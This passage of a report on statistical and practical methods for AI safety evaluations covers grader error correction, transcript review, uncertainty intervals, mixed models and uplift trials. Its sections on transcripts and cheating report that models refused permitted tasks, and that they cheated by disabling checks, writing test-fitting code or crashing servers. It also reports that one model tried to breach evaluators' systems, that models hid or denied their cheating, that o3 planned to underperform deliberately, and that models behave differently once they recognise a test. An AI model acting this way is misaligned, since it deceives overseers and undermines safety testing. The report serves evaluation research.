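Here β₀ is the average, "grader" is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for the human, and "model" is +1 for A and −1 for B. The gap between the graders is therefore 2β₁, and the gap between the models is 2β₂. The analysis also estimates nine cutpoints that divide the underlying scale into ten marks, so the step from 3 to 4 need not be as large as the step from 9 to 10. The analysis is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. Analysts can add terms for the length of an answer, the difficulty of a question or a grader's bias toward a particular model.

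Dubois and colleagues tried the method on simulated marks for 100 answers. The analysis detected that the automated grader was stricter than the human and that model A was better than model B. They then added a second automated grader, from B's family. The results suggested that each grader favoured the model from its own family, but the ranges partly overlapped and a firmer conclusion would have needed more data.

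In another example, graders seemed to disagree badly. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between graders, was below zero, which is worse than chance. Agreement improved substantially when the analysis removed each grader's average strictness, so most of the disagreement had come from consistent differences in strictness rather than erratic grading.

A grader that is equally strict with every model will usually rank them correctly, but its marks can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. A grader that favours models from its own family can reverse the ranking. The framework lets an institute find out which of these problems it has. Its examples use simulated data, so they don't show how large the biases are in AISI's real tests. It also uses human marks as the standard, which is unreliable where experts disagree.

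Grades can depend on one another, much as runs can. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) examines graders that mark a shuffled batch of answers together. A good statistical model of these marks needs an effect that carries over from one answer to the next, one for the start of the batch, and one that raises or lowers marks across the whole batch. Shuffling keeps these effects from always falling on the same answers, but it doesn't make the marks independent. Testers with the budget for it should probably have the grader mark each answer separately.

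### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Suppose a model truly succeeds in 10% of its runs. The grader recognises 90% of the successes, but it also passes 5% of the failures. In 1,000 runs, it will pass 90 of the 100 successes and 45 of the 900 failures, so the reported success rate is 13.5%, and a third of the reported successes are false. Testers who know the two rates can recover the true figure:

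(13.5% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 10%

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The correction matters most when successes are rare. With this grader, a model that could not complete any task would still score 5%, which might cause alarm if the test were about making a pathogen.

In practice, testers can only estimate the grader's error rates from answers that people have also marked. Suppose people mark 200 answers as failures, and the grader passed ten of them. The 95% confidence interval for the false-pass rate then runs from about 2% to 8%, so the corrected success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, before allowing for other uncertainty. The Network also mentions prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that use a small set of human marks to correct a large set of automated ones.

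A random sample of 200 answers would contain only about 20 successes, too few to establish whether the grader recognises 90% of successes. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide with co-authors from both AISI and CAISI, recommends sampling deliberately from every kind of outcome and from doubtful cases. The analyst then has to weight the results back to the original mix of answers. Ideally, the human markers should not know what the automated grader decided.

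The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same. A newer model may write longer, more confident answers that the grader wrongly passes more often, and testers who reuse last year's error rates would mistake the extra errors for progress. They therefore need people to grade some of each new model's answers.

### Reading the transcripts

A correct grade can still mislead if the model never attempted the task. Testers have to read the transcript to check whether it did. The transcript records what the model wrote, which tools it used and what the tools returned.

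UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) analyses 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. Many transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. People read a selection of failed runs from ten of the tasks, and the institute's team then used software to measure the length and make-up of all the transcripts. The team also searched for key phrases and had another language model, GPT-4.1, look for particular statements in a small sample.

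The model AISI calls B4 did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its runs. It kept submitting refusals through the answer tool, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Another model, B5, refused in 10% of its runs, and 31% of its transcripts contained a warning about the developer's usage policy. Several others gave up on hard tasks. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to high.

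AISI did not publish corrected pass rates, and said it was unclear whether the models would have solved more tasks without these faults. The effect could be large. For example, a model that passes 20% of all its runs but refuses 30% of them has passed 29% of the runs it attempted. Its pass rate without refusals could still differ from 29%, because the tasks it refused may be easier or harder than the rest. In the minister's test, the safeguards are off, so any remaining refusals would be faults to investigate.

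*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases that show how large such errors can be. A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on one benchmark by 16%, and an overly strict answer key understated Claude Opus 4.5's result on another by 17%. The paper also examined the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer service benchmark with the faulty answer keys, and found that errors and ambiguities had understated by nearly 50% how often leading models succeeded on all five attempts at a task.

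Scanning transcripts with a language model is affordable but needs checking too. AISI paid about £300 to scan ten failed runs from each of the nine models for a set of statements. Scanning the full collection at that price would have cost roughly £21,000, or somewhat less if successful runs are shorter. AISI only spot-checked the scanner's output and acknowledged that statistical validation would have been better. The later guide by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues reports that a keyword search for refusals missed many of them because models refuse in such varied language, and that a language model meant to classify transcripts sometimes started doing the hacking task itself.

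### Passes by unintended routes

Transcripts can also reveal passes that a model did not earn. In 2025, CAISI went back through its old transcripts to look for them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains the method. Three language models read each transcript alongside the intended solution and a list of known tricks, and each gave its suspicions a confidence score from 1 to 10. The reported cases had an average of at least 5, and people confirmed every successful one. NIST published these shares of runs that passed by an unintended route:

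| Benchmark | Unintended route | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Finding the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looking up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks, or writing code that only suits the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version (known security flaws) | Crashing the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

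CAISI did not give the total number of transcripts. For its SWE-bench Verified figures, five models each attempted 498 tasks once, making 2,490 runs. CAISI found seven invalid passes among them, five by OpenAI's o4-mini and two by its o3. Removing these would lower o4-mini's score by one percentage point and o3's by 0.4, too little to matter for most purposes.

On CVE-Bench, however, removing the invalid passes would cut the average score by almost five points, about the same as the gap between the two models in the minister's test. All these shares are minimums, since the reviewers may have missed some cases. Unsuccessful attempts at an invalid pass were much more common. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess a hidden code on Cybench without solving the puzzle, and none succeeded.

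CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) reports that the centre now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in hacking tests to software installation and approved websites. It also rewrote its instructions because some rules the models had broken were ambiguous or missing. CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected runs if rule-breaking is rare, and says the grader could fail them automatically if it is common.

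Whether evaluators discard runs that break the rules or count them as failures can decide the result. METR (2026) estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Counting rule-breaking runs as failures, as METR normally does, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

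Counting these runs as failures makes sense for a company that wants a dependable assistant, because the model did not do as it was told. In a test for a dangerous ability, it could be falsely reassuring, because a model that took a shortcut might also have managed the task properly. Real attackers don't follow the testers' rules either, and crashing a hospital's server does the same harm whichever flaw the attacker used. Discarding the runs avoids choosing between pass and fail, but METR lost its data on several of the longest tasks that way. The best remedy is to close the loophole and repeat the affected tasks. If there is no time for that, the institute should at least report the score twice, once with those runs counted as passes and once with them counted as failures.

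Better benchmark design would reduce the problem, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers cannot anticipate every shortcut, and recent results support them. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model the institute checked had tried to break the rules of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) counted five models and reported that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat at a rate of 14.1%. More capable models did not try more often. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and a model tried to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

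Asking the models about it afterwards did not work well, because they did not consistently admit what they had tried and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI therefore has people review transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, and says that, as far as it knows, no invalid passes remain in those results. This review slows the work down, which is a problem when a minister wants an answer before a release.

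### Models that recognise a test

Some models also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. The Network treats this as a threat to external validity, because the clues that reveal a test are unlikely to appear in real use.

Even a trivial clue can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour, displayed the folder name "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later. Recognising a test can also affect a model's measured ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly because performing too well would be penalised.

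The effect on a measured tendency can be large. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10% of real tasks, but in only 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises three-quarters of the test runs, the testers will measure

0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%

Suppose its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95% of the runs. The measured rate falls to 2.4%, and the new model appears safer although it has only become better at spotting tests. Testers could correct a grader's errors by measuring them against human marks, but they can't make the same correction here because they know neither the rate in real use nor the share of runs that the model recognised.

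The Network asks testers to report any awareness of being tested that a model expresses and to discuss how it might have affected the results. It adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers therefore can't isolate the effect by comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with the other runs, because it may have recognised the test in some of those too. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since a far-fetched scenario is more likely to make the model suspect a test and also more likely to change its behaviour for other reasons.

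A randomised experiment would be more informative. The testers could remove a suspected clue, such as the folder name, from a random half of the runs and compare how often the model breaks its instructions in each half. A clear difference would show that the clue affects the model's behaviour. If there is no difference, the model may still be responding to another clue that the testers have not thought of.

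## Analysing scores and reporting uncertainty

Once the testers have checked the grades and read the transcripts, they have a table of passes and failures with one row for each run. Calculating a score from this table is easy, but estimating how far that score might be from the true score is harder, partly because "the true score" could mean two different things.

### Accuracy on these questions, or on questions like them

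*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as NIST AI 800-3, explains how to estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy covers only the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy covers the whole population of similar questions, most of which nobody has written.

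The average score in the table is usually a good estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but their margins of error differ. The margin for benchmark accuracy reflects only chance variation between the model's runs, while the margin for generalized accuracy also reflects the choice of questions.

Suppose there are n questions with K runs each. The variance between questions, σ_b², measures how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to the next. The variance within questions, σ_w², measures how much single runs vary around that chance. The standard errors are

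wider population: √[(σ_b² + σ_w² ÷ K) ÷ n]

fixed benchmark: √[σ_w² ÷ (nK)]

A between-question variance of 0.16 and a within-question variance of 0.08 add up to 0.24, or 0.60 × 0.40, so they fit a model that scores 60%.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error, wider population | Standard error, fixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one run each | 100 | 4.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 questions, ten runs each | 1,000 | 4.1 points | 0.9 points |
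| 400 questions, one run each | 400 | 2.4 points | 1.4 points |

For estimates about the wider population of questions, 900 extra runs on the same questions reduce the standard error by less than a point, and even a million runs could not bring it below 4.0. Adding 300 new questions halves it. But a new break-in task costs far more than another run, so an institute might sensibly choose repeat runs.

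The minister needs generalized accuracy, since real attacks will be on networks other than the institute's practice ones. Benchmark accuracy is better when the questions are fixed. In the Network's joint tests, for example, institutes use the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain a gap between their results. With ten runs per question, the correct standard error is 0.9 points, and an institute that used the 4.1-point figure instead would wrongly attribute some discrepancies to chance.

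Repeated runs help more when testers compare two models on the same tasks, because using the same tasks cancels much of the variation between tasks. In the minister's test, the five-point gap had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 8.5 points with one run per task. If each model has a within-question variance of 0.08, luck in individual runs makes up about two-thirds of the remaining variation, and ten runs per task would narrow the interval to about 2.8 to 7.2 points.

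### Error bars for small tests

In 2024 it was still common to print the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged evaluators to report a standard error with every score and to compare two models' scores question by question. The wider-population formula above is from that paper.

Miller also warned against trying to remove the noise between runs by setting the model's randomness to zero. A model that had a 55% chance of answering one true-or-false question correctly and a 45% chance on another may then always get the first right and the second wrong. This turns noise that repeated runs could have averaged away into a permanent difference between questions. In Miller's example, the variance that repeated runs cannot remove triples, from 1/12 to 1/4.

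These intervals depend on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argued that evaluators should not rely on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

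That shortfall is tolerable for many purposes. The usual intervals are much worse near 0% and 100%, where scores on tests for dangerous abilities often fall. If a model gets 19 of 20 questions right, the usual formula gives an interval of 85% to 105%. Impossible intervals still appear in research. *Sparse Binary Reward Degrades Agent Uncertainty Quantification in Multi-Seed Evaluation* reports a 95% interval of −13% to 65% for a success rate, and points out the problem.

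Better methods are easy to use. The Wilson interval, published in 1927, includes every true rate for which the observed score would be unsurprising. For a score of 19 out of 20, it runs from 76% to 99%. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a description of how plausible each true rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior is that all rates are equally likely, the range for this score is almost the same.

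Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method for a single model and Bayesian methods for harder cases. Their main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because they drew the true rates from the distribution they used as the prior. When they tried mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones.

The usual formula breaks down completely when a model never succeeds. The score is 0%, the standard error is zero, and the interval has no width. Suppose the institute also asks the new model to carry out complete break-ins on 60 different practice networks, with one run at each, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time solves

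(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The 60 failures are therefore consistent with a true success rate as high as nearly one in 20. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, the institute would need 299 runs without a success. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of the bound.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) contains a real case. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures across 40 scenarios, and the main method gave an interval of zero width. The paper added an exact upper bound of 8.8% so that nobody would read the result as certainty. (This is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is a little higher than a one-sided bound like the one above.)

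The bound also holds only if the runs are independent. If the testers had used only six networks, with ten runs at each, and all ten runs at a network always turned out the same way, they would in effect have six results. Six failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 39%.

### Questions that come in groups

For benchmarks with groups of related questions, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between results in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

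Another approach is the bootstrap, in which a computer redraws the data at random thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and records how much the score changes. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on agents that operate computer programs, warns that redrawing only the runs greatly understates the uncertainty because it leaves out the differences between scenarios. A cluster bootstrap redraws whole groups, while a hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the items within each group. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the hierarchical bootstrap gives more cautious intervals.

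No resampling method works well with only a few groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small language model on maths problems made from templates by changing details. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of problems. When they came from ten templates, it was 9.2 points, but ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide as with 100 templates and contained the right score only 51% of the time. A cluster bootstrap raised this to 85%. For a set of 40 software tasks from two projects, the cluster bootstrap's intervals contained the right score 53% of the time. With one project they never did, because every resample contained the same project.

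Qiu solved most of this by borrowing information from outside the test. In a pilot on other problems, the correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74. With ten problems per template, the ordinary standard error needs multiplying by

√[1 + (10 − 1) × 0.74] ≈ 2.77

which turns 3.4 points into 9.4, close to the 9.2 that Qiu measured. Intervals widened in this way contained the right score at least 93% of the time. The same correction did not work for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where the figure was 76% with ten templates. That is unfortunate for tests of misuse, because a patient attacker can keep trying.

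The institute could easily run into this problem. If its 730 break-in tasks use only eight practice networks, it should treat the tasks as eight groups and look for earlier results that show how much networks differ.

### Mixed models

A generalized linear mixed model handles the groups, the questions and the AI models being compared in a single analysis. Let p_ij be the probability that AI model j passes question i on one run. A simple version is

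log[p_ij ÷ (1 − p_ij)] = μ + θ_j + b_i + c_ij

b_i ~ Normal(0, τ_b²), c_ij ~ Normal(0, τ_c²)

The left side is the log-odds of success. It can take any value, so the terms on the right can add up to anything without producing a probability below 0% or above 100%. Each term has its own job:

- μ is the average log-odds over all the AI models and questions.
- θ_j is how much better or worse AI model j is than average. It is a fixed effect, meaning a separate number for each AI model, because the testers want to know about these particular ones.
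- b_i is how easy question i is for every AI model. It is a random effect, meaning that the analysis treats the questions as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation τ_b.
- c_ij allows question i to suit AI model j unusually well or badly, and is also a random effect.

"Mixed" means that the model combines fixed and random effects. If several tasks share a practice network, the analyst adds another random effect for the network.

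Suppose μ + θ_j is 0.405, which corresponds to a 60% chance on a typical question. Leaving out c_ij, the chance is 92% on a question with b_i = 2 and 17% on one with b_i = −2. If τ_b is also 2, the average over the population of questions is only about 56%, because easy questions can't raise a 60% chance by as much as hard ones can lower it. That average is the generalized accuracy, so an analyst who skips the averaging and reports 60% overstates it.

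NIST's *New Report* describes how the method performed on results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). For GPQA-Diamond, the comparison of 95% intervals came out as follows:

| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
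|---|---|---|
| Simple average, with the textbook standard error | Much wider than it should be | Valid, but the widest of the three |
| Average over repeated runs, with the right formula for the estimand | Valid and much narrower | Valid and somewhat narrower |
| Mixed model | Not part of the comparison | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

Some pairs of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions) but not in generalized accuracy (expected accuracy on new questions). One model can therefore be better on a public leaderboard's questions while its lead is too uncertain to predict which model will do better on new ones.

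The analysis also estimated how hard each question was. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 AI models, but the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to how hard questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions are hard for people and AI models, or that the labels are wrong even for people. Either way, an institute should be careful about using security experts' "easy" and "hard" labels for break-in tasks to measure a model's progress.

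Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks show why splitting the variance is useful. The AI models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent from run to run, but their performance varied more from question to question. Adding questions would therefore help most on the penguin task, while repeating runs would be more useful on Formal Fallacies.

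### AISI's version

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's Bayesian form of these models, with free software for fitting them. Runs are grouped by question, questions by subdomain (such as one coding benchmark), and subdomains by domain (such as coding). Every AI model has results at each level. The analysis estimates all the levels together and moves each group's estimate towards the average of the groups around it, which statisticians call partial pooling.

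A simple example shows the effect. Suppose a model passes 60% of break-in tasks overall, but 9 of the 10 tasks at one stage. If the differences between stages suggest giving the overall rate as much weight as 20 tasks, the estimate for that stage is

(9 + 0.60 × 20) ÷ (10 + 20) = 70%

The same calculation gives 87% for a stage where the model passes 180 of 200 tasks, because there is far more evidence that the stage really is easier.

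HiBayES also needs priors. In its first example, the prior for overall performance is a bell curve on the log-odds scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of the probability between success rates of 12% and 88%. Another prior, for how much the domains differ, favours differences of only a few percentage points.

In that example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, with overall performance about halfway between the two. A plain average over all the questions would be 78%, because most of them test reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues regard the plain average as an overestimate, but it measures something different, which is accuracy when every question counts equally. Testers have to decide whether the two domains should count equally instead.

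The HiBayES paper is also rather harsh on conventional methods. It says that a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, needs the same number of results from both domains. Only the paired version does, and there is no reason to pair coding questions with reasoning questions. In a second example, which compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, the t-tests and HiBayES found similar differences.

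HiBayES is more useful in the third example, in which four AI models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for agents. Most tasks were either passed on every run or failed on every run, whereas an ordinary binomial model predicts more tasks with a mix of passes and failures. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate from a shared distribution, fitted the data better according to WAIC, a measure that estimates how well a statistical model would predict new results. By this model's estimates, more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty but did not help o1 on hard tasks.

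The beta-binomial model also did better than a "null" model that left out reasoning effort. But the null model was an ordinary binomial one, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from including reasoning effort and how much came from using a beta-binomial distribution.

Luettgau and colleagues say HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. This claim needs careful reading, because the GAIA example had about ten runs per task but 11,650 runs in total, so the estimate for each task could draw on thousands of runs from other tasks. An institute with only 15 runs in total would have nothing but its prior to add to them. A method that needs few runs is still attractive, because running an agent on a single task can cost hundreds of dollars, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*.

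One HiBayES rule is also risky with so little data. It treats two AI models as performing equally well if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model with 5 passes in 10 runs has such a wide interval that the rule would count it as equal to almost any middling model. It is safer to calculate the interval for the difference between the two models, and call them equivalent only if that interval lies within a margin the testers chose beforehand.

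A later study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical Bayesian models with ordinary intervals, a bootstrap that redraws questions, and a cluster bootstrap. The methods that ignored grouping gave biased estimates, which could make two AI models look different when they were not. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. This is good evidence for using hierarchical models when runs are expensive. However, a strong prior can also make an estimate stable, even if it is inaccurate.

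### How far to trust the models

Statisticians disagree about how many of these methods evaluators need. The talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness* calls Miller's paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic", and argues that generalized linear models have long been able to solve nearly all of these problems. But richer models need more assumptions, and critics can challenge them on several grounds.

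A statistical model may have the wrong structure. The mixed model above assumes that results are independent once it has allowed for ability and difficulty. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 AI models on a public leaderboard and tried six ways of explaining how their answers were related. None fully explained the connections between questions. Many of the AI models were also modified copies of a few originals, so treating them all as independent evidence would exaggerate the precision of the results.

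The usual defence of a model with explicit assumptions is that people can check them. NIST makes this point about mixed models, and claims an advantage for them only when they are well specified. As a precaution, an institute can also calculate the simple average and its clustered standard error. If the two analyses differ by much, the institute should find out why before releasing the result.

Priors cause more trouble in safety testing than in ordinary benchmarking. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of 14,042 questions from the answers of 1,000 AI models, and with that much data its priors hardly mattered. The prior matters much more when an institute has only 60 break-in attempts, all of which failed. A prior that treats all success rates as equally likely then gives a median estimate of 1.1% and a 95% upper bound of 4.8%. The bell curve that HiBayES uses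 for overall performance, applied directly to the success rate, gives about 5% and 10%. Before any testing, that curve assumes less than a 2% chance that the true rate is below 10%, which makes no sense for a task that most models can't do.

Luettgau and colleagues answer that HiBayES makes its priors explicit, so other researchers can criticise them. They also recommend simulating results from the prior before looking at the data, which would have exposed the problem immediately in this case. That seems a good reply as long as the institute publishes its priors and shows how the results change under another reasonable prior.

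The objection about sampling is harder to answer, because generalized accuracy assumes that the questions are drawn at random from a population, and benchmark builders seldom do this. Miller describes the population as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. If the testers collected whatever tasks were easy to find, no formula can show how the model would do on the tasks they missed.

A better compromise is for testers to report the interval for generalized accuracy, explain how they chose the tasks, and state that the real uncertainty is at least that large. Reporting only benchmark accuracy would avoid assumptions about a larger population of tasks, but it would not answer the minister's question. Testers can also recalculate the score with different weights for each type of task. If a plausible change in the mix moves the score by ten points, a three-point margin of error understates the uncertainty.

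### What the interval leaves out

Even a good mixed model accounts only for factors that the testers varied. If they used one prompt and one automated grader throughout, the model's uncertainty interval does not show how much the score depends on either choice.

Suppose different but equally reasonable wordings of the instructions would shift a model's score with a standard deviation of two points. With 730 tasks, one run each and a score of 60%, the ordinary standard error is 1.8 points. Including the wording brings it to

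√(1.8² + 2²) ≈ 2.7 points

With 10,000 tasks, the uncertainty would still be 2.1 points because every task shares the same wording. Dividing the original 730 tasks among five wordings would reduce it to about 2.0 points without extra runs.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured these effects by varying several factors at once. In one experiment, three automated graders judged whether 141 replies to hazardous prompts were safe, with every combination of five wordings of the grading instructions and three randomness settings repeated eight times. The 50,760 judgements cost about $12. Disagreement between the graders over particular replies accounted for 44% of the variance, and the wording for less than 5%. Intervals that ignored these sources of variance contained the right value 80% of the time, compared with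 93% for intervals that included them.

The 44% rose to 87% when Messing analysed the same data on the log-odds scale, and to 61% with three leading closed models as graders. The low figure for wording may be an underestimate, because a language model wrote the alternative wordings, which may have been too similar. But disagreement between graders was a major source of variance in every analysis.

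Messing found that the ordinary standard error on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 57% too small. But the corrected standard error also includes uncertainty from the choice of AI model, which is irrelevant to an institute testing one particular model. For each AI model's average score, the ordinary confidence intervals still contained the right value 93% of the time.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calculates the smallest difference that a benchmark can detect between two AI models. It finds that a grader's preference for one model over the other sets a lower limit on this difference, and that only adding graders, not questions, can reduce that limit. If all the graders share the same preference, adding graders won't help either, and the institute needs human marks.

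Averaging scores over prompts may be wrong when the test measures a dangerous ability. The testers spent days looking for a good prompt because a determined attacker would do the same, so they want the score under that prompt. They should report the result as conditional on that prompt and try other wordings to check how fragile the result is. In contrast, any variation caused by the choice of language model used as a grader is pure error, because that choice doesn't affect what an attacker could do.

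### Reporting to officials

Governments like thresholds, but scores near a threshold are hard to interpret. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a rule that treats a model as worrying once it gets 25% of answers right, and ask whether 24.9% is harmless and 25.1% risky. Suppose one model passes 24 of 100 independent tasks and another passes 27. A rule based only on the scores would clear the first model and flag the second. With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the probability that the true rate exceeds 25% is about 44% for the first model and 70% for the second.

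Officials would do better to decide before the test how likely it must be that a model is over the danger threshold for them to act. If they choose 20%, they should act whenever the probability is 20% or higher. Statisticians can calculate the probability, but ministers have to choose the cutoff, because it depends on how they weigh a false alarm against a missed danger.

The 60 failed break-ins need careful wording too. "The model cannot break into networks" is false, or at least unproven. "We found no evidence that the model can break into networks" is true, but it would be just as true after three attempts, and a busy reader will probably take it to mean the same as the first sentence. The institute should give the number of attempts and the highest success rate that the result leaves open. For the minister, it could write:

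> The model tried to break into 60 practice networks and failed every time. A model that succeeds about once in 20 attempts could still fail all 60, so this result does not prove that the model can't break in. We tested the model on its own, without unskilled people using it. Real networks may also be easier or harder to break into than our practice networks.

"Once in 20" is easier to picture than 4.9%, and the note avoids the phrase "95% confidence", which people often misunderstand. Shortening the note to "the model succeeds once in 20 attempts" would be a mistake, because it would present the upper limit as an estimate.

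A regulator may have to compare the result with a legal or technical limit, and needs to know what happens when attackers try repeatedly:

> In 60 attempts on 60 different practice networks, the model completed no break-ins. At 95% confidence, its success rate per attempt on networks of this kind is below 4.9%. This test therefore cannot show that the model meets a limit of 1%. To show that, we would need at least 299 attempts without a success. If the rate were 4.9%, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. We switched the model's safeguards off, so the result does not show how well they work.

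A technical reader should be able to repeat the calculation and find its weak points:

> The model succeeded in 0 of 60 runs, one on each of 60 networks. We estimate the average probability of success per run over the population of networks described in our sampling plan. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 4.9%, and the exact two-sided 95% interval is 0% to 6.0%. As a sensitivity check, we also used a uniform prior, which gives a 95% upper bound of 4.8%. These figures assume that the runs are independent, the networks are representative and the grader missed no successes. The figures exclude variation from prompt wording because we used one prompt, which we fixed before the evaluation. We attach the model version, tools, computation limit, grading rules, transcript review and analysis code.

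## Experiments with people and measurements after release

In its note on the failed break-ins, the institute had to tell the minister that it had tested the model without unskilled people. A better benchmark would not fill this gap, because a person still has to turn the model's answers into a real break-in.

A model's test scores can differ widely from what people can do with its help. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could use it to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. People may not get a model's full performance even when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models beat novices without them on seven of eight biology benchmarks, and beat experts on three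 of the four that had expert scores. Yet the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends that developers report scores for people alone, the model alone and the two together.

### Designing an uplift study

Most uplift studies are randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which gets the model, or a control group, which doesn't. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them. All but one were randomised trials. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

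*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most careful published experiments with people, a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. About half of them had language models, and the rest had only the internet.

An institute can't recruit real criminals, so it has to use stand-ins such as students, whose motives are different. Participants' experience with AI also affects the results, because someone who has never used a chatbot may gain little from one today but a lot after six months of practice. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training before dividing them into groups. Payment influences how hard people try, but a large bonus for success gives the control group a reason to cheat.

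The control group's tools are the baseline, so to answer the minister's question, that group should again have the best open-weight model. Adding a third group with only a search engine would also show how much the new model helps compared with searching alone, but the study would need 50% more participants.

Keeping AI away from a control group is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that search engines now include AI answers and that participants can use a chatbot at home. In a drug trial, by contrast, patients usually can't get the experimental drug outside the study. Hong and colleagues supplied laptops that blocked AI tools, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasional use. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest an amnesty after the study, so that people can admit to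 cheating without losing their pay.

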